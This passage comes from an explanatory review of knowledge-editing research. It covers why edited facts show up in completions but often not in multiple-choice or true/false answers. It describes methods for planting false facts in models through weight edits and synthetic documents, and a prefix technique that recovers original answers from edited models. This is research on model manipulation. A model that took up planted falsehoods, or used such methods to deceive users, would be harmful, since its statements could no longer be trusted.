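|---|---|---|
| Facts to be edited, before editing | 5 | 30 |
| The same facts, after editing | 90 | 65 |
| Comparison facts, before editing | 90 | 80 |
| Comparison facts, after editing | 90 | 72 |

For the edited facts, the right answer is the edit target throughout. The raw gap is 90 − 65 = 25 points.

Editing raised the model's completion score by 85 points and its selection score by 35, a difference of 50 points. This is twice the raw gap between the edited model's two scores, because the unedited model already selected many of the targets. In Gu and colleagues' results, AlphaEdit had no raw gap, but it raised generation by 59.9 points over the unedited model and selection by only 45.7, a gap of 14. Part of this gap arises because selection started higher and had less room to rise. AlphaEdit achieved 73 percent of the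 possible improvement in generation and 69 percent in selection, while RLEdit achieved 66 and 12 percent.

Before editing, the comparison facts, which the model already knew, have a gap of 90 − 80 = 10 points. That leaves 15 of the edited facts' 25 points to explain. After editing, the gap for the comparison facts is 18 points, although nobody edited them, so the edits have evidently made the model worse at multiple choice in general. The edited facts' gap is only 7 points larger than that. The other 8 points are also an effect of editing, but they come from general damage to the model, not from how it stored the new facts.

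The gap can also be measured among successful edits only. Suppose the model selects 610 of the 900 targets that it writes, and 40 of the 100 that it doesn't. Leaving out the failed edits gives 100 percent for completion and 68 percent for selection, a gap of 32 points. This gap is useful in practice because it shows how often an edit that passes the usual completion check will fail at selection. It is necessarily larger than the raw gap here, because choosing edits by their completion result sets the completion score to 100 percent. The comparison facts must be filtered the same way. If the edited model selects 675 of the 900 known facts that it completes, or 75 percent, their gap is 25 points and the excess for edited facts is again about 7. Choosing edits by their selection result would reverse the direction of the gap. The model writes 610 of the 650 targets that it selects, or 94 percent,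 so the same data would show a gap of only 6 points in favour of selection.

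## Why an edit may reach one format and miss another

Faulty scoring and the gaps that models show on ordinary facts account for only part of the difference between formats. Four features of the edits themselves could account for the rest:

- **Shortcut.** The edit links Danielle Darrieux's name to the word "English" without changing what the model takes her mother tongue to be.
- **Format-specific readout.** The edit changes the stored information, but the later layers turn it into the word "English" more easily than into the letter "B" or the word "True".
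- **Key mismatch.** A new prompt changes how the model represents Darrieux, so the edited weights have less effect.
- **Surviving original answer.** "French" remains available in parts of the network that the edit did not change.

More than one of these could be true of the same edit. These models process text from left to right, so the internal state at "Darrieux" depends only on the text up to and including her name. Later words cannot weaken what the edited weights add at that position, but they can affect what the model does with it afterwards.

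### A shortcut from subject to answer

Liu and colleagues compare editing to an adversarial attack, such as adding faint, meaningless noise to a picture of a panda so that an image classifier labels it a gibbon. Editing also involves finding a small change that produces a chosen output. A link from "Darrieux" to "English" would be enough for that, but it would be of little use when the answer is "B" or "True".

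To look for such links, the researchers added "not" to the edit prompt, the test prompt or both. The table shows how often the answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, edited with MEMIT, exactly matched the target.

| Edit prompt | Test prompt | Is the target the right answer? | CounterFact (%) | zsRE (%) | WikiCounterfact (%) | MQuAKE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | "is" | Yes | 98.2 | 95.5 | 77.5 | 96.7 |
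| "is" | "is not" | No | 69.4 | 87.0 | 6.2 | 60.0 |
| "is not" | "is not" | Yes | 97.8 | 94.8 | 73.7 | 95.6 |
| "is not" | "is" | No | 81.5 | 83.5 | 43.6 | 79.0 |

On CounterFact, the edited model usually answered "English" even when the prompt contained "is not". Liu and colleagues conclude that "is" and "is not" have little influence on the output, but they report no results for the unedited model. An unedited model might also continue "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English", which would make a true sentence. Or it might ignore the "not" and write "French", which would mean that the model handles edited and unedited facts the same way. Without knowing how often the unedited model gives each answer, it is unclear how much of the 69.4 percent comes from the edit.

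This problem affects the last row less. The edit prompt there said that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English, but the edited model still completed the plain statement with "English", so the editor had installed nearly the opposite of what the edit sentence meant. This happened in 81.5 percent of cases on CounterFact, whereas *AlphaEdit* reports that unedited Llama 3 prefers the target to the original answer in only 7.9 percent.

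The WikiCounterfact results do not fit a pure shortcut, in which the words after the subject make no difference. The target should then appear about as often after "is not" as after "is", but the rate fell from 77.5 to 6.2 percent. All nine editors scored between 4.2 and 8.2 percent on this test in Llama, which contradicts the paper's statement that every method collapses on every dataset. But the target was still more probable than the original answer in 80.3 percent of the negated prompts. The edit seems to have favoured the target over the original answer after both phrasings, but after "is not" some third continuation was usually more probable than either.

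Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, did include the unedited model. They edited facts, for example changing the founder of Microsoft from Bill Gates to Steve Jobs, and then asked other questions about the same subject, such as when Microsoft was founded. On these questions, unedited GPT-J gave the edit target (Steve Jobs in this example) an average probability of 0.63 percent. This rose to 54.15 percent after editing with ROME and 33.45 percent with MEMIT. On questions about the same relation but a different subject, such as who founded Amazon, the target's average probability stayed at or below 2.51 percent. They call the excess probability *editing overfit*, and for these two editors it depends mainly on whether the question is about the edited subject.

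Both editors also raised the average probability of the correct answer on two-hop questions, such as which university the founder of Microsoft attended, from 5.2 to about 18 percent. A simple link from "Microsoft" to the words "Steve Jobs" could not have done this, because it would not supply the name of his college.

In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe a related problem they call over-generalising. After ROME changed the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to Britain, the model also gave answers related to Britain when asked about his wife. They attribute this to where ROME makes its change. In a prompt such as "Marco Reus is a citizen of", the relation comes after the name, so the model's state at the name cannot contain it. To find where the model processes the relation, they applied Meng and colleagues' tracing method to the relation's tokens. In GPT-2 XL,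 the last token of the relation mattered far more than the others, and information about the relation built up there until about layer 36 of 48. ROME acts earlier, at the subject. Part of this result is unsurprising, because the last token of the relation was also the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

Two studies of repeated edits also suggest that an edit's key depends on the subject but hardly on the relation. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) used MEMIT to edit two facts about the same subject in GPT-J. The two keys pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity close to 1), and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the second edit concerned another subject. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) explains that the edited weights can return only one value for a given key, so two facts with the same key conflict.

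Overfitting is therefore real, but it may not be why edited models fail true/false tests. Zhang, Ye and colleagues developed an addition called LTI, which trains the edited model to process the prompt as an unedited model would if it had just read the new fact. In GPT-J edited with MEMIT, LTI reduced the target's probability on other questions about the subject from 33.45 to 19.96 percent. If overfitting caused the true/false failures, LTI should also raise true/false accuracy, but in Liu and colleagues' Llama results, MEMIT was less accurate with LTI than without it on all four datasets. The three editors with the highest true/false accuracy on CounterFact also gave the target after "is not" more often than MEMIT did. LTI may have weakened the edits in general, which would lower both the target's probability and true/false accuracy, but these results give no sign that models that overfit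 more do worse on true/false tests.

### Readouts specific to a format

A locate-then-edit method in effect adds a vector at the subject, chosen to make the model complete one sentence with the edit target. In other formats, the model uses the same vector to produce different outputs. As an invented example, suppose that before the edit, the logit for "English" is 4 below the logit for "French" in the completion, and the logit for "True" is 3 below the logit for "False" in the judgment. Logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities.

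| Format | Margin before the edit | Margin after | Change | Probability of the right word, of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, "English" over "French" | −4 | +3 | +7 | 2% → 95% |
| True/false, "True" over "False" | −3 | −2 | +1 | 5% → 12% |

The edit shifted the model toward the new fact in both formats, but changed its answer only in the completion format. A test that records only the chosen word would score the edit as a success in the completion format and a complete failure in the other.

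For a small added vector d, the margin in a given format changes by roughly g · d, where g describes how sensitive that format's margin is to the state at "Darrieux". The editor chooses d to suit the completion's g and never calculates the g of the true/false prompt, which may point in a very different direction. If the effects scaled in proportion to d, raising the true/false margin to zero would take a vector three times as large, which would push the completion margin to +17 and probably damage other facts.

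The same shift can also work for only some facts. If the true/false margins of many facts were spread evenly between −3 and 0 before editing, a shift of 1 would change the verdict on a third of them. Gu and colleagues' RLEdit results may be an example, since the edits changed the model's probabilities far more than its choices from a list.

Studies of multiple choice suggest where the vector would have to act. Wong and colleagues found that models choose an option before they look up its letter. They also trained a probe on science questions to score each option just after the model has read it. Using states from the middle to late layers, the probe then picked the right option every time in an unrelated task about the colours of objects. Models thus seem to have a fairly general signal for whether an option fits. The Darrieux edit would have to raise this signal for "English" above that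 for "French". The model would then still have to output the matching letter, a step that earlier work cited in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* attributes partly to "correct letter heads". An attention module has several heads working in parallel, and these heads promote a letter according to its place in the list.

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied judgments by five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Each model judged the same texts both on a scale from 1 to 5 and with labels such as "Yes" and "No". One model rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers traced the components behind each kind of answer and found a shared group in the middle and late layers, followed by separate groups for each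 format. In Gemma-3-12B, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed served both formats, 9 served only ratings and 5 served only labels.

They then recorded the activity of the shared components during a five-star rating and inserted it into a prompt that would normally receive a negative label. In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the label to the positive one in at least 99 percent of cases on four of the five tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, it did so in at most 25 percent of cases on any task. Feldhus and colleagues mostly attribute such failures to the format-specific components, but acknowledge that the shared activity could differ between formats.

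They also switched off the shared components and had the models complete factual statements. The Gemma models recalled fewer facts, but the Llama and Qwen models did not. So in the Llama and Qwen families, which Gu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also used, completing a fact does not seem to depend on the components that judge texts. An edit could plausibly change a model's completions without changing its judgments, or the reverse. However, the shared components were identified using tasks such as judging grammar and similarity, and fact-checking may work differently. With these components switched off, Qwen2.5-7B correctly judged 84.0 percent of the claims in CREAK, a fact-verification dataset, compared with 81.5 percent before.

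A model may use different components for two versions of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) varied features such as whether a sentence was active or passive, and found that the components responsible for one version often could not account for the model's behaviour on another. In some cases, neither version's components could account for the behaviour on the other, though this did not happen in arithmetic.

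None of these studies tested edited facts. They make format-specific readouts plausible, but nobody has yet shown that an edited vector reaches the readout for completions but not the one for true/false judgments.

### A mismatched key

The ROME formula shows what happens if a new prompt changes the key. If the model represents the subject with key k′ instead of k, the edit adds

Δk′ = β(v − Wk), where β = (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

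When the two keys are identical, β is 1 and the edit has its full effect. When β is 0.4, the model receives 40 percent of the correction. If the margin in the toy example changes in proportion, the completion margin rises by 2.8 instead of 7 and ends at −1.2, so the model still answers "French". The edit succeeds only if β is above about 0.57.

*Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) measured this kind of similarity for edited subjects. Rephrasing and shuffling the word order generally reduced it from 1.0 to below 0.4, sometimes to the level of an unrelated key. Adding long context left it between 0.2 and 0.9.

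Such large drops are hard to reconcile with how well edits survive ordinary paraphrases. Zhang, Ye and colleagues found that GPT-J preferred the new answer to the old one on 99.3 percent of paraphrases after ROME edits, compared with 15.5 percent before. Preferring the new answer to the old one is a lenient test, but edits at less than 40 percent of their strength should still fail it more often than this.

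An edit can fail when the prompt uses a different name for the subject. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) report that ROME's success rate fell from 99 to 73 percent in LLaMA2-7B and from 96 to 53 percent in GPT-2 XL when the prompt used a synonym for the subject. The four formats compared here all use the same name, so renaming cannot explain the gaps between them.

Because models process text from left to right, key mismatch also cannot explain failures caused by text after the subject. The answer options in Gu and colleagues' test come after the question, and the "not" in the negation experiment comes after the subject, so neither changes the key. A changed key is more plausible in Liu and colleagues' true/false test, where a system message comes before the statement. ROME computes its keys using short random openings that contain no fact-checking instructions.

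If the system message is the problem, moving the instructions below the statement should restore the edit, because the text before "Darrieux" would then be more like the text used for editing. Moving them would not fix a readout problem.

*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) shows that text before a prompt can undo an edit. Its technique, MEMENTO, adds a prefix that recovers original answers from models edited with MEMIT, which shows that these models could still produce them. With the prefix, the keys change, the edited layers contribute less, and the original answer regains support in the later layers. MEMENTO is designed to recover original answers, so an ordinary instruction may have a much smaller effect.

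### An original answer that survives elsewhere

An edit changes what a few feed-forward layers retrieve for the subject, but other parts of the network may still supply the original answer. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied edited models that went back to their original answers. One edit replaced Joe Biden with Donald Trump as the model's answer for the US president. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump", but with "Joe Biden" if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first.

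In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit succeeded on every edit prompt, but the model still gave the original answer in 34.5 percent of cases after a question of this kind and in 72.5 percent after a Wikipedia summary about that answer. These rates would be lower for a typical set of edits, because Xie and colleagues built their test from facts on which a ROME-edited model had already reverted to the original answer.

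Researchers took internal states from runs with the added text and inserted them into runs without it to find where the original answer came from. Inserting early-layer states at the subject made the new answer less probable. Inserting late-layer states at the end of the prompt made the original answer more probable than the new one. In the early layers at the subject, the original answer always ranked below the new one, so it probably entered the computation later.

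Xie and colleagues traced the original answer's return to certain attention heads in the later layers. Switching these heads off in the ROME-edited Llama model lowered the original answer's probability from 57.2 to 35.6 percent and raised the new answer's from 16.5 to 20.7 percent. The original answer was still more likely, so the heads explain only part of its return. Some drop was also to be expected, because they had selected the heads for promoting the original answer.

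Another difficulty is that the heads may have copied "Joe Biden" from the prompt instead of retrieving it from the weights, since all the added texts involve the original answer and two of the three kinds repeat it outright. A multiple-choice question also shows the original answer, so a model could either copy or retrieve it, whereas a true/false statement shows only the edit target, so the original answer, "French", could come only from the weights.

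*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) gives an example in which the original answer does not appear in the prompt. Researchers trained Qwen3 on the false fact that Japan's official language is Swedish, then asked for the official language of the country where the author of *Naruto* is a citizen. The model recalled that the answer was Swedish, but then added that "in reality" it was Japanese. Both answers were available to the model, and reasoning gave it a chance to return to the old one. Davidson and colleagues' retrained models accepted both old and new answers as true, which is also consistent with the original fact surviving retraining.

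Using the edit prompt itself, Cao and colleagues calculated how much each layer added to the log-probability of the original and new answers before and after successful edits in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. Attention in the middle to late layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and feed-forward modules together suppressed the original. If only this suppression keeps the original answer from appearing, the answer could return in a format where the suppression is weaker. The same study includes two tests with prompts that raise doubts about the edited fact. In LLaMA2-7B, ROME succeeded on every edit prompt, but on only 3 percent of the prompts in one of these tests and 41 percent in the other.

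Changing a statement into a question can also change how strongly a model favours one of two competing answers. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) gave models a false fact in the prompt and compared how strongly they favoured the false and the true answer. GPT-2 and Pythia favoured the false answer when the prompt was a statement to complete. When it was a question, GPT-2 favoured the two almost equally, and Pythia favoured the true one on average. Llama changed the least. These results are only loosely comparable to those for edited facts, because the false fact was in the prompt and the repetitive wording of the original test encouraged copying.

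If the format gap arises because the original answer survives the edit, edits should fail most often on facts that the unedited model knew best. Switching off the components that promote the original answer, such as "French", should also make the edited model more likely to judge the new statement true. Switching them off would not help much if the model had no way of turning the new fact into the answer "True".

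### Tests that would separate the explanations

One test is to run the edited model on the edit prompt, record the vectors that the changed layers output at "Darrieux", and insert them at the same token while the model reads the true/false prompt. If the verdict changes to "True", the edit had been too weak in the new context, which suggests key mismatch. If the verdict stays the same, the edited vector was probably already present and the problem occurs later in the computation. Calculating β for both prompts would be a quick first check.

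Another approach is to train a probe on unedited facts to identify a person's mother tongue from the model's internal states, then apply it when the edited model gives the wrong verdict. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) used probes in a test of 18 open models on figures from the myths of ten cultures. Probes identified the right figure in 79 percent of cases, while the models selected it from ten options in 67 percent and produced it in free text in only 26 percent. Much of the knowledge the models failed to express was therefore present in their internal states.

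A probe at "Darrieux" would probably detect "English" even if the edit were only a shortcut, because the editor put a vector there to produce that word. A probe at the end of the statement would be more informative, especially if the researcher also tested statements about other relations, such as where she was born. Detecting "English" in all of them would suggest a shortcut.

The third test is to compute the edit from several formats at once and then try it on wordings the editor has not used. The table lists what each explanation predicts if it is the main cause of a wrong true/false answer.

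| Main cause | Insert the vector from the edit prompt | Probe at the end of the statement | Edit on several formats at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Verdict stays wrong | "English", whatever the relation | Helps if the examples include statements to reject |
| Format-specific readout | Verdict stays wrong | "English", only for her mother tongue | Helps, including on new wordings |
| Key mismatch | Verdict becomes right | Little sign of "English" | Helps if the editor also computes keys from the new prompts |
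| Surviving original answer | Verdict mostly stays wrong | "French", or both languages | Helps if the new vector also suppresses "French" |

Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained a model on thousands of exam questions in four formats, and their results suggest that variety can help. An edit, however, has to fit one fact into a small change of the weights. The choice of examples also matters. When Zhang, Ye and colleagues added paraphrases of the new fact to MEMIT's edits, results improved on paraphrases and worsened on every other task. Adding other facts about the same subject, such as where Microsoft has its headquarters, improved results on all four tests of overfitting.

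Multi-format edits would face the same risk. If every true/false example about Darrieux had the answer "True", the editor could just link her name to that word. The examples would also need statements that are false under the edit, such as that her mother tongue is French or Spanish. The state at "Darrieux" is the same in all these statements, so a single vector would have to lead to "True" when the sentence ends in "English" and to "False" when it ends in another language.

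## Which editing methods hold up across formats

Most experiments on answer formats test one family of editors and add one new format. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared seven editors from four families on the same facts in several formats, using their benchmark HalluEditBench. Only in-context editing, which states the new fact in the prompt, clearly improved the models' answers across the new formats. The other six editors helped slightly or did harm, including GRACE, a memory-based editor that scored highest on the original questions.

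### Seven editors and five types of question

Huang and colleagues started from 143,557 facts in Wikidata, a public database, and removed those with more than one right answer, such as which countries have diplomatic relations with Canada. They turned the rest into questions for the chat versions of Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B. Each model got between 12,600 and 14,400 of them wrong, and the researchers sampled about 2,000 of these wrong answers per model for the editing methods to correct.

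The score on the original questions before editing is therefore zero, which makes gains easy to interpret. Scores on older datasets don't start at zero. Before any editing, Llama2-7B scored 37.5 percent on zsRE and 61.4 percent on WikiBio, another common dataset.

GPT-4o then wrote five more questions about each fact, and the researchers checked the questions by hand. In one case, Llama3-8B had named Pierrepont Hill as the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago, and the edit was meant to change that answer to El Cerro del Aripo.

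| Type | Question | Right answer | Score from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "What is the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago?" | El Cerro del Aripo | Near 0% |
| Rephrased | "What is the name of the highest peak in Trinidad and Tobago?" | El Cerro del Aripo | Near 0% |
| "Yes" | "Is El Cerro del Aripo the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago?" | Yes | 50% |
| "No" | "Is Pierrepont Hill the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago?" | No | 50% |
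| Four-option | The original question with Mount Kilimanjaro, Mount Everest, El Cerro del Aripo and Pierrepont Hill as options A to D | C | 25% |
| Reversed | "Which country has El Cerro del Aripo as its highest point?" | Trinidad and Tobago | Near 0% |

The two yes/no questions test whether the edited model rejects its original answer, which Liu and colleagues' true/false test did not do. The four-option question is easier than it looks, because a model that correctly locates Everest and Kilimanjaro has only two options left.

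Three of the seven editors use fine-tuning. FT-L and FT-M train a single layer, and LoRA trains small matrices added to the existing weights. ROME and MEMIT are locate-then-edit methods. On the original questions, the editors generally ranked, from worst to best, FT-L, FT-M, MEMIT, ROME, LoRA, in-context editing, GRACE. FT-M, which scored close to 100 percent on the older datasets, corrected only about 60 percent of the wrong answers in Llama2-7B and Mistral.

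This order did not hold for the five new question types. GRACE scored clearly below the unedited model on all five, and FT-L and LoRA scored below it on some. The paper shows these scores only in charts without printed numbers, so readers can see the direction of each difference but not its exact size.

Huang and colleagues' conclusion that most editors improve generalisation "only slightly" covers five question types together, so it could hide a large gain on one of them. An editor that raised the score on rephrased questions by 60 points and left the other four types unchanged would raise the average by only 12 points. A gain of that size on rephrased questions would be consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that ROME's edits survived rewording almost intact. The unedited models also started above zero on all five types. Guessing alone would give an average of about 25 percent, so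 the new formats left less room for improvement than the original questions did.

### Why the prompt works and the codebook fails

In-context editing adds a sentence such as "The highest point of Trinidad and Tobago is El Cerro del Aripo" to the prompt. The attention modules can use those words at any later position, whether the model has to write the name, match it to option C or compare it with a name in a yes/no question. The model handles each task as reading comprehension, which its training has covered in many formats, so it doesn't have to retrieve a stored fact in each one. The reversed question also becomes easy because the prompt contains both the mountain and the country.

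GRACE adds a codebook to one layer. Each entry pairs an internal state, recorded while the model processed an edited question, with a replacement state that leads to the right answer. If a new prompt produces a state close enough to a stored one, GRACE inserts the replacement. Otherwise the model runs unchanged. The state depends on the wording of the whole prompt, so asking about the same fact in a new format can easily produce a state too far from the stored one to trigger the replacement.

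*MEMOIR* (2025), which introduces a rival editor, shows the same weakness in GRACE when questions are only reworded. In its tests on zsRE, GRACE scored a perfect 1.00 on the edited questions and on irrelevant ones, but between 0.02 and 0.46 on rephrased questions. ROME reached 0.96 on rephrased questions in the most favourable setting. Yang and colleagues similarly found that adding a task instruction to the edited question removed nearly all of GRACE's success in free generation.

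GRACE scored lower than the unedited model in new formats. An inactive codebook would have left the score unchanged, so the codebook must have been active on some of these prompts and made the answers worse. The most likely reason for the worse answers is that the replacement state leads the model to produce "El Cerro del Aripo", which is wrong when the answer should be "C", "Yes" or "Trinidad and Tobago".

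The yes/no results support this explanation. GRACE's scores fell on both types of yes/no question, whereas a model that had only become more likely to say "Yes" would have scored higher on one type and lower on the other. Either the edited model accepted fewer new facts and more old ones, the opposite of the edit's purpose, or it often replied with something other than "Yes" or "No". The published scores do not show which happened, but a count of replies containing neither word would.

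Huang and colleagues also asked unrelated questions about the same subjects, such as the capital of Trinidad and Tobago, and measured how often the answer stayed the same after editing. GRACE changed more than 60 percent of these answers in Llama3-8B and Mistral, and did worst of the seven editors in Llama2-7B. *MEMOIR*, by contrast, reported a perfect score for GRACE on irrelevant questions. Perhaps GRACE's codebook is active on many prompts that share the edited subject but few others. That would not explain the drop on rephrased questions, where inserting the stored answer should help.

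### What in-context editing costs

The in-context editor in HalluEditBench had an advantage it would not have in practice. The researchers put the one relevant fact in the prompt, without worked examples, so the editor did not have to find it among many other edits. An assistant with thousands of edits would need a retrieval system to find the right fact, and every retrieved fact would take up space in the prompt.

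Two older editing methods have this search built in. SERAC (2022) uses a trained classifier to decide whether a prompt concerns one of its stored edits, and its developers tested it partly on true/false questions. EREN (2024) stores edits as notes and has the model answer from them when they are relevant. Both methods predate the current generation of chat models, and HalluEditBench included neither.

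Putting a fact in the prompt can also change answers to unrelated questions. In Llama3-8B, in-context editing left unchanged about 60 percent of the answers to unrelated questions about the same subject. The rate was about 80 percent for geography and 40 percent for entertainment. Every other editor except FT-M left fewer than 40 percent unchanged in that model. The measure counts any change as damage, even from a wrong answer to a right one.

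The more serious weakness appears when a user objects. After the edited model answered the original question, Huang and colleagues told it that its answer was wrong and asked it to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether El Cerro del Aripo was the highest point. They repeated this for up to ten turns and recorded how often the model still replied "Yes". In-context editing and GRACE, the two best editors on the original question, held up poorly. Scores for ROME, MEMIT and FT-M barely changed between turns in Llama3-8B and Mistral. In Llama2-7B every editor's score fell sharply, so the model mattered as much as the editing method.

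This test changes the question format as well as adding pressure, because the opening question is open and every later one is yes/no. GRACE had trouble with yes/no questions even when nobody objected, so its low score may have little to do with pressure. A model that always answers "Yes" would also look perfectly robust. The result is more informative for in-context editing, which did well on the new formats without an objection and badly with one. A plausible reason is that the prompt then contains both the inserted fact and the user's denial, while the weights still favour the original answer.

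Slocum and colleagues found the same weakness in Llama 3.3 70B with far more elaborate prompts. For each false fact, they had Claude write 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible, and kept the best. A second model then argued against the claim for four turns, and the prompted models often abandoned it. One first maintained that Kansas voters had approved an abortion amendment in 2022, when they had rejected it, but ended by apologising for a narrative that did not add up.

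*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports an attempt to remove this weakness by training a model to treat any fact in its system message as true. For each of many facts, the researchers generated 200 to 500 documents written as if the fact were true, then trained the model to predict those documents with the fact in the system message. The trained model believed facts supplied this way more firmly than an ordinary prompted model did, but it still gave way when users pushed back, and it fell short of models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

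### Distilling the prompt into the weights

If a model can use a fact in any format when the fact is in its prompt, its answers could be used to train a copy to answer without the fact in its prompt. This is called context distillation. *MULFE* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduces SIDE, an editor based on this idea, and a benchmark of 285 edits written as short passages instead of triples.

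SIDE first picks out the names in a passage and generates questions to which they are the answers. It then trains the model on the passage itself and on the replies of a teacher, which is the same model with the passage in its prompt. To strengthen the influence of the passage, SIDE adjusts the teacher's probabilities:

log p(teacher's answer) = (1 + λ) log p(answer | question, passage) − λ log p(answer | question) + constant.

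Suppose, for example, that the passage raises the probability of "English" from 10 to 60 percent and lowers that of "French" from 90 to 40 percent. With λ = 1, "English" gets a weight of 0.6² / 0.1 = 3.6 and "French" gets 0.4² / 0.9 = 0.18. After rescaling, the teacher gives "English" a probability of 95 percent, compared with 60 percent from the prompt alone, so the student learns from a much firmer answer.

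The benchmark has three levels of question. At the lowest level, the model completes a fragment of the passage. Questions at the second level mostly reword the content, often as a direct question, and those at the third require reasoning or a summary. The results below are for GPT-J, scored by exact match. The last column gives the share of previously correct answers to unrelated questions that remain correct.

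| Method | Completes a fragment (%) | Answers a reworded question (%) | Answers a reasoning question (%) | Keeps old answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 8.5 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 100 |
| Passage in the prompt | 85.3 | 70.3 | 38.7 | 85.3 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 76.2 | 52.8 | 23.7 | 90.7 |
| MEMIT | 20.4 | 18.0 | 18.1 | 99.7 |
| ROME | 20.0 | 22.1 | 19.0 | 98.1 |
| SIDE | 73.2 | 59.6 | 36.0 | 90.5 |

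The second row, where GPT-J had the passage in view, provides a baseline for the format gap. GPT-J still did 15 points worse on reworded questions than on fragments, so a gap of that size probably reflects harder questions. The gap was 23 points for fine-tuning on the passage and 14 for SIDE. By this comparison, SIDE's edits lost no more between the two levels than a model loses when it can read the text, while ordinary fine-tuning lost about 8 points more. The two levels do not cover exactly the same facts, so these differences are approximate.

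ROME and MEMIT show almost no gap only because they failed at every level. Both need a subject, a relation and an object, so Wang and colleagues had to convert each passage into this form automatically. DocTER had the same difficulty with its news articles. These two rows are therefore weak evidence of how well a correctly specified ROME edit carries over between formats.

Wang and colleagues illustrate their task with a yes/no question, whether the series *Ginny & Georgia* premiered before 2020, but the three levels do not separate yes/no questions from other questions. GPT-J is also a base model from 2021, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

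*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* applies the method to Qwen3-32B, a much larger and more recent model. Gemini 3 writes a short story that explains the new fact, for example how a company came to appoint a new chief executive. The model being edited generates facts about the company from its existing knowledge, such as the slogan, and writes questions that require both the new fact and an existing one. A teacher with access to the story answers the questions, and a student trains to match the teacher's probabilities. The student's prompt omits the story 90 percent of the time.

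The first three columns below come from MQuAKE edits. The last comes from FictBio, a set of realistic updates involving invented people, and covers questions that combine the new fact with older knowledge. The models answered without reasoning first.

| Method in Qwen3-32B | Original question (%) | Rephrased question (%) | Neighbouring facts still right (%) | Multi-hop question, FictBio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
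| ROME | 78.0 | 52.5 | 69.9 | 3.0 |
| MEMIT | 93.2 | 65.1 | 75.4 | 3.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.6 | 72.0 | 76.1 | 4.3 |
| Fine-tuning on rephrased direct questions | 100 | 100 | 52.7 | 86.5 |
| Distillation on rephrased direct questions | 99.8 | 99.3 | 61.2 | 88.7 |
| Distillation on multi-hop questions | 98.6 | 96.6 | 83.3 | 93.8 |

AlphaEdit lost 26 points when the question was reworded, while the methods in the last three rows lost at most 2. Two of those three had trained on rephrased versions of the same questions, so the comparison overstates how well they handle rewording. The method in the last row had not trained on direct questions of that kind, so its 96.6 percent is better evidence that varied training generalizes to new question forms. It also did the least damage to neighbouring facts. The experiments include no multiple-choice or yes/no questions.

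On FictBio, most of the gain over AlphaEdit came simply from training on questions. Plain fine-tuning on direct questions reached 86.5 percent on multi-hop questions, and the stories and multi-hop training added about 7 points. ICE, another method in this paper, scored only 46.8 percent on rephrased MQuAKE questions. It is another form of context distillation, unlike the ICE in HalluEditBench, which is in-context editing.

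### Fine-tuning on synthetic documents

For each false fact, Slocum and colleagues wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true, then had a language model produce 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. They used no teacher and, in their main experiments, no questions. The 24 facts ranged from plausible recent events to claims that openly contradict basic science.

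One study tested two editing methods, prompting and synthetic documents, in three formats. The first was an open question, and the second offered one true and one false option. The third gave the model full descriptions of the true and the false world and asked it to reason about which was right. Results on the first two formats were similar, so when the model stated a fact in answer to an open question, it generally also chose that fact from the two options. RLEdit and UltraEdit did not achieve this consistency in Gu and colleagues' tests. The third format was harder, and neither prompting nor synthetic documents did well there with the most implausible facts.

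Smaller models may still have a gap between formats. When the researchers repeated the training on models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, scores on open questions were near the maximum and changed little with size, while scores on two-option questions rose with size. Gemma and Qwen 3 (without reasoning) also sometimes scored about 20 percent lower than Llama on the two harder formats. Most work on editing uses models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which may not show the close agreement between formats found in the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

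The probability the unedited model gave to the false option in the two-option questions also predicted where training would succeed. Slocum and colleagues found that it explained about 60 percent of the variation between facts on most of their tests. The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted success much less well.

The same study tested AlphaEdit with open questions, practical tasks and indirect reasoning. It sometimes installed one aspect of a fact but failed to produce a coherent belief. In the Kansas example, the researchers told each model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. The model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed, whereas the AlphaEdit and prompted models correctly answered that it had failed.

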